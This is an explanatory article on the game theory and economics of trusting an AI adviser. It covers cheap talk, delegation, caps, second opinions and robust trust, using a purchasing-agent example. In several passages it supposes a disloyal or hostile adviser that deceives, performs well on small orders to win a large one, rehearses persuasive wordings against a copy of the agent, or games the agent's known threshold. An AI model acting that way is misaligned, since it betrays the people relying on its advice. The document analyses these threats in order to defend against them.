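# Trust Between a Human-Controlled Agent and an Advisory AI System

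## The agent, the adviser and what it means to trust

Trust between a human-controlled agent and an advisory AI system is a problem in game theory, economics and AI safety. The agent, a person or software working for one, has to make a decision. The adviser is an AI system that knows more about the matter and recommends what to do. The agent would like to use that knowledge, but the adviser may be bad at its job or may serve someone else's interests, and the agent can rarely tell from the recommendation alone. Most of the basic theory comes from economists, who studied the human version of this problem, between employers and workers or lenders and borrowers, long before AI systems gave advice.

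For example, a company might buy its components through a software agent that spends the company's money and decides whether to place each order. Before a large order, the agent consults an AI adviser that a different firm built and runs. The adviser has data on thousands of suppliers, compared with the agent's few dozen. That firm may also earn a commission from some of those suppliers, and the agent cannot tell whether it does.

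Arrangements like this are close to current practice. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an authorised agent that handles a purchase from browsing to payment and compares recommendations from several platforms. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, and warns that people may struggle to tell a recommendation that serves them from one that serves a sponsor. The company and the adviser's owner share some interests, since a buyer who keeps getting bad advice will leave. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls such situations mixed-motive, and says that problems of trust, deception and commitment arise in them.

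### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief, an act or a quality of the other party. Here, trust is the agent's belief that the adviser will serve the agent's interests. Reliance is acting on the advice in a way that leaves the agent worse off if the advice is bad. Trustworthiness is the adviser's actual tendency to serve the agent's interests, whatever the agent believes.

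Philosophers draw some of these distinctions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry also treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, but it reports that most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor. Annette Baier identifies that factor by how we react to failure, since we can feel betrayed by a friend but only disappointed by a broken alarm clock. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adopts Baier's distinction and avoids the word "reliance" for AI models because it reserves the word for objects to which nobody attributes intent. A purchasing agent can ignore this dispute because it needs an estimate of what the adviser will do and a rule for acting on that estimate, neither of which depends on whether the agent could feel betrayed.

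An agent's trust in an adviser doesn't always match its decision to follow the advice. An agent with a deadline and no other source of information may act on advice it thinks poorly of, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". An agent may also think well of the adviser but decline its advice because the order is too large to risk a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives another reason to measure trust and reliance separately: someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, which doesn't show whether they would accept its correct advice and reject its mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

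*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person believes a system is as trustworthy as it actually is. Over-trust means believing the system is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust means believing it is less. Under-trust also harms the company, because it fails to place good orders.

The philosophical literature treats both competence and will as conditions of trustworthiness, and an adviser can lack either. These failings pose different problems for the purchasing agent. An incompetent adviser makes mistakes throughout its work, while a disloyal one makes apparent mistakes where they benefit its owner and may be excellent everywhere else, including on any test the company sets.

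Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues roughly that software has no will to doubt. In his view, an AI model is a function from inputs to outputs, so it makes sense to question its ability and predictability but not its benevolence and integrity. But he separates trust in a tool from what he calls human-AI-human trust, where somebody with potentially conflicting incentives deploys the tool. The purchasing adviser involves this second kind of trust. Even a reader who thinks an AI system can have no interests of its own has to ask about the interests of the firm that runs it.

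### Who knows more, and who can do more

The agent and the adviser are unequal in knowledge and in power, and the two inequalities need not favour the same side.

The adviser knows more about the suppliers than the agent does. The adviser or its owner may also know more about how the adviser was built, how often it errs and who pays for its recommendations. Its advice costs nothing to send and the agent cannot verify it on arrival, so economists would call it cheap talk. In *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) expect that humans will ultimately be in control in many cases, but say that even a human who only observes an AI system already cannot fully understand its reasoning and recommendations.

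The balance of power depends on the set-up. If the adviser only sends text, the company has most of the power because its agent can ignore the advice, cancel the contract or, where the company runs the adviser on its own machines, switch it off. The adviser can still mislead the agent. If the company has connected the adviser to its ordering system to save time, the adviser can also do damage directly. Bertino and colleagues worry about a slow drift in that direction, in which people hand over some decisions, stop paying attention, and then hand over more. The agent's formal right to dismiss the adviser also gives it little power if it cannot tell when to use that right.

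### When a single piece of advice is worth taking

Suppose the agent faces one recommendation and will never deal with this adviser again. Good advice gains the company G. Bad advice loses it L. Ignoring the advice leaves the company where it was, at zero. Write p for the probability that the advice is good. Relying then has an expected value of

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

and the agent should rely when this is above zero. Rearranging gives

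p > L / (G + L).

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, traces the rule to the sociologist James Coleman, who published it in 1990. With G = 10 and L = 90 (in thousands of dollars, say), the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. An agent that puts the chance of good advice at 0.8 expects to gain 8 and lose 18, so it should decline, even though it thinks the advice is probably right. If good advice instead gains 90 and bad advice loses 10, a probability just above 0.1 is enough. The decision therefore depends on the stakes as much as on the adviser, and the same agent can sensibly rely on an adviser's word about staplers but not about turbines.

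The threshold also depends on the assumption that the agent's payoff is zero if it doesn't use the component. If that payoff is R instead, the threshold becomes (L + R)/(G + L). A safe alternative worth 5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. If the agent would lose 5 by going without the component, the threshold falls to 0.85.

The rule's single probability, p, has to account for doubt about both the adviser's loyalty and its competence. Suppose a loyal adviser gives good advice 96 percent of the time, and a disloyal one does so 48 percent of the time, because the supplier paying the commission is sometimes the best one anyway. For p to exceed 0.9, the probability that the adviser is loyal has to exceed 0.875. If a loyal adviser gave good advice only 88 percent of the time, even certainty about its loyalty would not justify the order.

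People do not quite follow this rule when the outcome depends on another person. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2003), participants chose between a sure payoff and a gamble, and stated the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would gamble. The sure payoff was 10, and the gamble paid either 15 or 8 (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019, *Trust Games and Beyond*). Gambling meant risking a loss of 2 for a gain of 5, so the threshold for someone indifferent to risk is 2/7, or about 0.29. Participants demanded a higher probability when a person's choice settled the outcome than when chance did, a difference researchers call betrayal aversion. A company could program its agent to add a similar margin to its threshold, but judged on expected payoff alone, the agent would then be turning down profitable advice.

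### Learning what kind of adviser it is

James objects that Coleman's rule doesn't explain where p comes from. The usual solution is to assume that the adviser has a type, a hidden and fixed characteristic such as being loyal or disloyal, which the agent learns about from experience using Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a belief about the adviser's type, considers how probable the new evidence would be under each type, and shifts its belief towards the type that made the evidence more probable.

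If the adviser above has an even chance of being loyal, the odds of loyalty start at 1:1. A loyal adviser is twice as likely as a disloyal one to give good advice (96 percent against 48), so each good recommendation doubles those odds. After three in a row, the odds are 8:1 and the probability of loyalty is 8/9, or about 0.89, just over the 0.875 the agent needs for the big order. If the next recommendation turns out badly, the odds fall to 8:13 and the probability to about 0.38, because a disloyal adviser is thirteen times as likely to give bad advice (52 percent against 4). It then takes another four good recommendations to bring the probability back above 0.875.

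All of this assumes that the agent eventually finds out whether advice was good, and that a disloyal adviser keeps giving good advice only 48 percent of the time. If a disloyal adviser behaved perfectly on small orders while waiting for a large one, its record would match a loyal adviser's, and the agent could learn nothing about loyalty from it.

People do adjust their trust based on a partner's conduct, roughly as the rule suggests they should. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, pooled 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a partner. The partner's rate of repayment had by far the largest influence on how their investments changed.

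Whether the other side has any reason to behave well depends on the equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by departing alone. The economist David Kreps's trust game shows that an equilibrium can be bad for both players. The first player decides whether to trust the second. If she does not, both get $0. If she does, he can honour the trust, and each gets $10, or abuse it, in which case he gets $15 and she loses $5. She can see that he would gain more by abusing her trust, so she does not trust him, and both get $0 when they could each have had $10.

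Repeated play can sustain trust between them. Suppose she trusts him until he abuses it once, and then never again. Honouring trust brings him $10 a round, while abusing it brings $15 once and then nothing. Let d be his discount factor, the weight he puts on the next round relative to this one. Honouring trust for ever is worth $10/(1 − d), which is at least $15 whenever d is at least 1/3. This works even if he is not a good person, as long as he expects enough future business.

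The argument weakens when players know which round will be the last. Buntain, Azaria and Kraus (2014), in *Leveraging Fee-Based, Imperfect Advisors in Human-Agent Games of Trust*, describe an experiment by Cochard and colleagues in which players knew there would be seven rounds. Repayment held up for the first five rounds and dropped sharply in the last two. In another experiment they describe, where any round could be the last, trust and repayment stayed fairly steady.

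### The investment game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the standard laboratory measure of trust. Two strangers each receive $10. The first decides how much to send to the second, the experimenters triple that amount, and the second decides how much to send back. They play once and anonymously, which rules out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to behave well. If both players care only about money, the second will keep everything, and the first will expect this and send nothing.

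However, EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching page on the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first players lost about 50 cents. In a second version, where new participants saw a summary of those results, first players sent about the same amount and gained an average of $1.10.

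The game became widely used. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) quotes a survey by the economist Colin Camerer, which found that the return to trusting in such games is "around zero", so the average first player is near the break-even point of Coleman's rule.

It is less clear that the game measures trust. Sending money is an act, so strictly the amount sent measures reliance, and people may send money for reasons other than expecting it back. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a test by James Cox in which the second player could not return any money. First players still sent $3.63 on average, against $5.97 in the ordinary game, so a good part of what looks like trust may be generosity. The evidence on this is not settled, as FORRT's *How to identify trust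 and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2026 replication of Cox's study with a mixed outcome.

The game also captures only part of the advice problem. The second player knows his own intentions but has no private knowledge about the world, and the first player sees immediately how much she got back. A company that follows bad advice may not find out for months, or ever. Buntain and colleagues came closer to the advice problem by adding five automated advisers. For a fee, the advisers reported how the second player had behaved in the previous round, and in some versions the second player could bribe them. In one-shot games, first players who bought advice earned no better returns and lost the fee. In games of several rounds, second players returned more when advisers were present, even when they could bribe them.

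### When the trusting party is software

Buntain and colleagues point out that software acting for people may not be able to count on the reciprocity that human players show each other. Other differences arise because people can copy a software agent, inspect it and persuade it more easily than one would like.

A seller can make a first pitch to a human buyer only once. Software, as Shen notes, gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input, provided the user controls the random elements. An adviser with a copy of the company's purchasing agent could therefore try a thousand wordings of a recommendation in private and send only the one that works. If many companies use the same agent, that wording will probably work on them too. Tools for this already exist, though they were built for legitimate purposes. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents a mock online shop that randomly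 varies its listings to measure what makes AI shopping agents choose one product over another, and predicts that sellers will use AI systems to tune their listings to such agents. The company can defend itself with the same method, by testing copies of its agent against deliberately bad advice before giving it a budget.

Inspection, too, can hurt or help the agent. An adviser that can read the agent's code may learn that the agent buys at any probability above 0.9, and aim for 0.91. But if the code contains a rule to cancel after one proven deception, the adviser has better reason to believe that threat than it would a human manager's.

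Persuasion is the most worrying of these, I think it fair to say on the evidence so far.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) collects several examples involving large language models, the text-generating systems on which such agents commonly run. Changing only an item's title can make recommendation systems built on these models show it more often, and specially written web pages can lead commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work on negotiations in which AI agents overspent and made unreasonable purchases. These are mostly studies of sellers, but an adviser is better placed to influence the agent, because the agent has asked for its opinion. Coleman's rule tells the agent to act when p is high enough, so it doesn't protect against an adviser that can persuade the agent to raise p.

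## An adviser whose bias is known: listen, delegate or ignore

An agent that knows exactly what its adviser stands to gain can allow for that bias when interpreting the advice. This is the simplest version of the problem, because the adviser has no hidden type for the agent to learn about. Even here, the adviser can't pass on everything it knows.

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the purchasing company needs between 0 and 1,000 units of a component, and its agent considers every number in that range equally likely. The adviser knows the right number. The agent wants to order exactly that many, but the adviser's owner earns a commission, so the adviser wants an order 50 units larger. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wants. The agent knows all of this, including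 the size of the adviser's bias. The adviser sends a message, the agent places the order, and they never deal with each other again.

Let the right order be t, the order the agent places be a and the adviser's bias be b, all in thousands of units. The agent loses (a − t)² and the adviser loses (a − t − b)², with b = 0.05.

### Why exact advice breaks down

If the agent takes every recommendation at face value, the adviser does best by recommending 450 when the right order is 400. If the agent foresees this and subtracts 50 from every recommendation, the adviser does best by recommending 500. No discount solves the problem, because when the right order is 400, the adviser will send whatever message leads the agent to order 450. That message therefore can't reliably mean that the right order is 450. This holds for any bias above zero.

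Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose the agent responds to one message with a small order and to another with a much larger one. An adviser that wants an extra 50 units may still prefer the small order, because the large one would overshoot its own target. It prefers whichever order is closer to t + b, so it sends the first message when t is below some cut-off and the second when t is above it. With more messages, the same reasoning applies to each neighbouring pair, so the messages divide the range into intervals and the adviser in effect reports only which interval the right order is in. Crawford and Sobel prove this for a much broader class of preferences than the squared losses used here. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected one, but the theorem stands.

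The widths of the intervals follow from the adviser's incentives at each boundary. An agent that knows only the interval will order its midpoint. At a boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, or it would shift the boundary. If the lower interval has width w, its midpoint is w/2 below the boundary, while the adviser's target is b above the boundary, so the distance between them is w/2 + b. If the upper interval has width v, the distance from the target up to its midpoint is v/2 − b. Setting the two distances equal gives

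v = w + 4b.

Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b, so the advice is most precise about small orders and least precise about large ones. An adviser paid on volume has little reason to recommend a small order when a larger one is needed.

If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

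2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can communicate at most three. Their widths, from lowest to highest, are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. In units, the adviser can credibly report "below 133", "133 to 467" or "above 467", and the agent responds by ordering 67, 300 or 733. When the right order is exactly 133, the adviser would like 183, which is about 117 away from both 67 and 300, so it has no reason to misreport.

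For two intervals the condition becomes 4b < 1. Once b reaches 1/4, or 250 units, only one interval remains. It covers the whole range, so the advice conveys nothing and the agent always orders 500.

There are also equilibria with fewer intervals, including one with a single interval, in which the agent ignores every message. The adviser then has no reason to make its messages informative, and the agent is right to ignore uninformative messages. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns the right order, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. The comparisons below assume they play that one.

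### Handing over the choice

Ignoring the adviser and ordering 500 gives the agent an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Listening cuts this to about 0.016, which is the sum of w³/12 over the three intervals, where w is the width of each interval. If the agent lets the adviser place the order, the adviser will order 50 units too many every time, for a loss of b², or 0.0025. The typical error, measured as the square root of the expected loss, is 289 units when the agent ignores the adviser, 126 when it listens and 50 when it delegates.

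*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these options and finds that a decision maker prefers delegating to a better-informed party over communicating with it, provided the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision maker's own uncertainty. The adviser has a reason to be vague because the agent can react to its advice, and delegating removes that reason. An agent that listens corrects for the bias and gets the decision right on average, but it loses detail. An agent that delegates accepts the bias and benefits from everything the adviser knows, which is better when the bias is small.

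The agent's expected loss from listening is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the largest number of intervals the bias allows.

| Bias b | Intervals | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Loss from ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
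| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

In this example, delegating beats listening whenever the adviser's advice is useful. For biases between 0.25 and about 0.289, the advice is useless, but delegating is still better than ignoring the adviser. Above that, the agent should decide alone.

Whether to delegate depends as much on the agent's uncertainty as on the adviser's bias. If the company knew the right order to within a span of 150 units, ordering the middle of that span would give a typical error of 43 units. Delegating to an adviser that always adds 50 would raise the error to 50. With a bias of 50, delegation reduces the typical error only when the span is wider than about 173 units.

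The adviser also loses from its own incentive to exaggerate. Its expected loss is about 0.018 when the agent listens, but would be 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting exact numbers honestly. Both sides would therefore benefit from a way to make the adviser's reports believable, and repeated interaction can sometimes provide one.

### Vetoes, caps and go-betweens

Delegation works only if the agent gives up the choice completely. Once the adviser has ordered 450, the agent can work out that the right number is 400 and would like to reduce the order. If the agent kept the power to do so, the adviser would foresee the reduction and order more, which would bring back the problems of cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically lowers the decision maker's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

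Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, give the user the power to make or veto every action that affects the payoffs, and say that this reflects current social norms. Dessein's result implies that such an approval step has a drawback even when the person approving is fully attentive. But his model assumes that the company knows the adviser's bias. Not knowing the bias is a reason to keep the veto, and the model leaves that reason out.

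A cap on the order does better than a veto here. Suppose the adviser may choose any order up to 1 − b, which is 700 units when the bias is 0.3. When the right order is below 400, the adviser orders 300 too many, as before. Above that, it orders the maximum of 700, and the error is at most 300 in either direction and usually less. The expected loss falls from 0.09 to 0.054, well below the 0.083 from ignoring the adviser. A spending limit can therefore make it worthwhile to delegate to an adviser that the company shouldn't otherwise delegate to.

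Dessein also identifies cases in which it is best to delegate to an intermediary, a third party who hears the advice and makes the decision. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.3 and the company hands the decision to a broker whose own bias is 0.15. Their biases differ by only 0.15, so the adviser can tell the broker which of two intervals the right answer is in, whereas it could have told the company nothing. The company's expected loss, which comes from the broker's bias and the vagueness of the advice, is about 0.066. This is less than the loss from deciding alone but more than the loss under the cap.

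Another possible remedy is to give the adviser a false target. If the adviser follows instructions but always adds 50, the company could state a need 50 units below its real one. Immorlica and colleagues analyse a related case, in which the user describes what she wants and the AI system searches for the best available option, subject to a fixed penalty that its designer built in. If the user knows the penalty and the available options exactly, and can state any preferences, she can cancel the penalty by misstating her wishes. If she is unsure which options are available, the same tactic can leave her with a worse result.

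### When the bias is unknown, large or of another kind

The case for delegation depends on the bias being small and known. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that b is 0.05 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1, meaning that the adviser would order a thousand units too many. The expected loss from unlimited delegation is then 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.102. This is worse than ignoring the adviser, even though the adviser is very probably almost harmless, because squaring the losses gives the rare bad case a lot of weight. A cap at 950 units limits the damage in that case and reduces the expected loss to about 0.031. So an agent that isn't sure of the bias should at least limit what the adviser can do. It needs a different analysis if the adviser may be actively working against it.

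The adviser in the model also knows the right order exactly. If it only has an estimate, the variance of its errors adds to the loss from delegating. Delegating to an adviser with a bias of 50 units and a typical error of 300 would be worse than the company's blind guess of 500.

It's less obvious that an AI adviser has a constant bias like this. Immorlica and colleagues argue that economists can reasonably model an AI consultant as having preferences, because training makes it act as though it were maximising something. But once deployed, such a system typically sees only its conversation with the user, so in their model its payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, not on what the user does afterwards. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser's payoff depends on the order itself. An AI adviser trained to seem helpful during the conversation may not favour large orders, and may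 instead overemphasise whatever is unexpected about a supplier. Immorlica and colleagues construct an example in which a rational user gains nothing from such an adviser even though all of its information is accurate. Subtracting 50 from its recommendations would not help. The constant-bias model fits better when the adviser's owner has tuned it to raise commissions.

Finally, the model assumes that the adviser can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* relaxes that assumption, and it describes another line of research in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie, because the other side can verify what it discloses. If a company could check invoices or penalize false statements, the cheap-talk problem would only partly apply, and the figures above would overstate how much the company loses by listening.

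### Delegating every decision

A company that is right to delegate one order might still be wrong to delegate all its orders, or all its decisions. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) address this problem for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Models like Dessein's assume a known bias. Herrmann and colleagues consider this unrealistic for AI, and they allow the agent to be uncertain about both the adviser's beliefs and its values.

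They begin with an adviser that shares the agent's values. Here they use a condition called total trust, from earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues. The agent totally trusts the adviser if, whenever it learns that the adviser expects some quantity X to be at least k, the agent also expects X to be at least k. In symbols,

E[X | adviser's expectation of X ≥ k] ≥ k,

for every quantity X and every number k. Dorst and colleagues proved that the agent does at least as well by delegating as by choosing for itself, on every possible decision, if and only if it totally trusts the adviser.

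Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states of the world, A and B, that the agent considers equally likely. The adviser gives A a probability of 0.8 when A is true, and gives B a probability of 0.9 when B is true. The agent must choose between an option that pays 1 in state A and loses 1 in state B, and a second option that does the reverse. If the agent chooses for itself, it expects 0 from either option. The adviser expects 0.6 from the first option when A is true and 0.8 from the second when B is true, so it picks the right one in both states, and delegating yields 1.

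The adviser's doubts can still make it refuse a winning bet. If a bet pays 1 in state A and loses 5 in state B, the adviser will decline even when A is true, because it expects to lose 0.2. The agent would have declined as well, so delegating does no harm. An overconfident adviser is more dangerous. Suppose it is always 99 percent sure of its answer but is right only 70 percent of the time. It is still better informed than an agent that thinks both states equally likely, so the agent gains by delegating on even bets. But if a right answer wins 1 and a wrong one loses 10, the adviser will accept the bet, expecting to gain 0.89, and will lose 2.3 on average. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of a right answer is above 10/11, or about 91 percent, and the adviser's is 70 percent.

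The requirement becomes much harder to meet when values may differ as well. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent can prefer delegation on every decision only if it would share the adviser's preferences after learning what the adviser believes and values. More exactly, if the agent with that knowledge would strictly prefer one action to another, the adviser must strictly prefer it too. And whenever the adviser considers one event more probable than another, the agent must consider the first at least as probable as the second.

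Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the proof and its conditions in the extended version of the paper. The adviser must be certain of its own beliefs and values. For any two possible actions, there must be a third that matches one of them in some states and the other in the rest. The agent must prefer one guaranteed outcome to another. When the adviser is indifferent between two actions, the agent must allow that it might choose either.

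The argument is by contradiction. If the agent would prefer one action and the adviser would choose another for some combination of beliefs and values, we can construct a decision whose two options differ only when the adviser has that combination. Delegating this decision makes the agent worse off, so delegation isn't best for every decision. The commission-earning adviser fails this way because, if the right order is 400, the company prefers ordering 400 to 450 and the adviser prefers 450.

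Herrmann and colleagues' term "near-perfect", for the alignment this theorem requires, should be read with care because the theorem counts disagreements and doesn't measure the losses they cause. A bias of 50 units and a bias of 300 both fail its requirement, although the company loses 0.0025 by delegating the order with the first and 0.09 with the second. The theorem also covers artificial decisions, constructed to expose a disagreement, that no company would ever face. In practice, it is a reason to specify which decisions the adviser may make, because no finite amount of success on one kind of order justifies handing over every decision.

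Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They accept that real AI systems rarely do so, which they think makes the problem harder, since near-perfect alignment is already difficult to achieve with a transparent and rational adviser.

### Limited delegation and reach

Restricting the decisions the agent may face makes disagreement with the adviser tolerable. In another of their examples, the agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will face a bet that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. The adviser's probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent believes the adviser is far too cautious, and that it always rains when the adviser's probability is 0.6 and never rains when it is 0.4. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, delegating makes the agent better off, because the adviser buys the bet exactly when it will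 rain. At any other price, the adviser makes the same choice the agent would make alone. The agent therefore never loses by delegating, even though the two would disagree about a bet priced at 0.9. The adviser would turn that bet down even when its probability of rain was 0.6, while an agent who knew this forecast would be sure of winning. This disagreement is only about beliefs, but the ordering problem is an example of tolerable disagreement about values.

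Better information doesn't always make up for a difference in values, even in a single decision. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On its own, the agent would open the box, for an expected payoff of 2. An adviser can first learn one value that isn't in the box. If the adviser shared the agent's values, delegating would raise the expected payoff to about 2.33. But this adviser values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than the agent does, and the agent doesn't know which. Delegating then has an expected payoff of about 1.92, so the agent should decide for itself.

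An adviser's reach, as they call the set of decisions and options it has access to, can matter more than its information or values. An AI purchasing system might have accounts with suppliers that won't deal with the company directly, or handle negotiations too fast for the company's staff. In their example, an agent faces one of three gambles at random, with expected values of 2, 0 and −1.67. It accepts the gamble if the expected value isn't negative, so its average payoff is about 0.67. An adviser with the same beliefs and values may also encounter two better gambles, worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average payoff across the five to 1.90. The agent would gain from delegating even if the adviser took a fee of 1 each time.

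Herrmann and colleagues observe that it can make sense to delegate even to an adviser that tries to minimise the agent's payoff, as long as the adviser's worst option is better than the agent's best. But an adviser with greater reach may also have much worse options. The adviser that orders from unfamiliar suppliers may also sign contracts that the company could never have signed by accident. To decide whether to delegate, the agent has to estimate which decisions will arise and how well the adviser will make them, and the adviser probably knows more about that too.

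### Asking a second adviser

If the company would rather keep the decision, it could ask for a second opinion. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) extend the cheap-talk problem to two experts consulted in turn. They find no equilibrium in which the decision maker learns everything. Consulting both experts is never beneficial when their biases run in the same direction, but always beneficial when they run in opposite directions. With opposing biases, the decision maker may even learn the exact truth if the experts can rebut each other in an extended debate.

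A company that consults two AI advisers, both earning commissions from suppliers, therefore shouldn't be reassured when they agree. It would do better to pair one of them with an adviser whose owner gains when the company spends less. This depends on the company knowing which way each adviser is biased, and finding that out may be the hardest part.

Giving the decision maker private information can also make an adviser's report less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows this for Crawford and Sobel's game with squared losses in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies other communication games in which a decision maker can be worse off with more advisers or with better outside information. The company therefore can't assume that its own data will add to what the adviser reports.

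*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the assistant will recommend, perhaps by asking the same tool the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. The client takes a weighted average of its own estimate, the adviser's recommendation and, if it consults the assistant, the assistant's recommendation. The adviser chooses its recommendation to bring that average as close as possible to its own target.

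Suppose the company's own estimate is 400 units, the assistant would also recommend 400, and the adviser aims for an order of 450. The company gives the adviser's number the same weight as its own estimate and the assistant's number twice that weight. If the company never consults the assistant, the adviser recommends 500, and the average is 450. If the company always consults the assistant, the adviser recommends 600, and the weighted average is still 450. A second opinion doesn't protect the company if the adviser can foresee it with certainty, because the adviser can adjust its own recommendation to offset it.

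If the company consults the assistant half the time, the adviser can't hit its target in both cases. Write A for the adviser's weight relative to the company's own estimate, P for the assistant's weight, q for the probability of consultation and k for P/(1 + A). Liu and Sinchaisri show that the adviser moves its recommendation away from the assistant's by

(1 + 1/A) × qk / ((1 − q)(1 + k)² + q)

times the gap between its target and the assistant's number. With A = 1, P = 2 and q = 1/2, this factor is 0.4. The gap is 50, so the adviser adds 20 to the 500 it would otherwise have recommended. The company orders 430 when it consults the assistant and 460 when it doesn't. It does better than before on average, but on the occasions when it skips the second opinion, it does worse than if the assistant didn't exist.

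These results depend on the client treating the adviser's number as an honest but noisy estimate. Crawford and Sobel's agent would consider why the adviser had recommended 520. A person in a hurry, or a purchasing agent programmed to average its sources, might not. The same mathematics applies to a well-meaning adviser whose target is the truth and who wants to offset an assistant's mistakes.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested part of this with 69 participants in an online forecasting game. When participants had recommendations from two AI sources, they used both but gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. A simple rule that shifted one recommendation to offset the other's error reduced the average error of the final forecasts but did not remove it. Some participants who had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice never sought it, and others tried to get it but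 failed.

When the adviser can only partly predict the assistant's answer, it offsets the part it can predict, and the rest adds to its loss. A company that wants a second opinion to have an effect should therefore get it from a source the adviser can't query, and should not reveal in advance whether it will ask for one.

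## An adviser that may be working against the agent: the trust region

The cap on orders was useful because the agent couldn't rule out a very large bias. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider an agent that can't rule out anything. With probability α, the alignment probability, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes. With probability 1 − α, it may send any message at all. The agent knows α but not which kind of adviser it has, and it makes no assumptions about how the untruthful kind behaves. It scores each possible way of responding to advice by

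α × (expected payoff if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any reports could cause),

and chooses the one with the highest score. In effect, the agent prepares for a hostile adviser, one that knows as much as an honest adviser and uses that knowledge to do as much harm as it can.

Suppose the purchasing company is considering a new supplier that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The company's agent must decide what share of a large order to place with this supplier, and the rest will go to an established but expensive one. The ideal share is 1 if the new supplier is reliable and 0 if it isn't, and the agent's loss is the square of the difference between the share it chooses and the ideal share. To minimize its expected loss, an agent that sees a 70 percent chance of the supplier being reliable should give it 70 percent of the order. The adviser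 reports its probability that the supplier is reliable, and an honest adviser's report is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

### Why the agent cuts back extreme reports

A hostile adviser can send any message, so all that matters to it is which orders the agent is willing to place, not which message leads to which order. If any message would make the agent place the whole order with the new supplier, the adviser will send that message when it thinks the supplier is unreliable.

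Once the agent has chosen a set of acceptable orders, it can therefore match messages to orders by considering only the case where the adviser is honest. If the adviser reports 0.6 and a 60 percent share is in the set, the agent should order 60 percent. If the adviser reports 0.95 and the largest share in the set is 67 percent, the agent should order 67 percent, because that is the acceptable order closest to the one an honest report of 0.95 would justify.

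Adding orders between the smallest and largest in the set does not make the agent worse off. A hostile adviser wants the largest order it can get if it thinks the supplier is unreliable, and the smallest if it thinks the supplier is reliable, so only an honest adviser would use the orders in between. The agent therefore only has to decide the smallest and largest orders it will accept.

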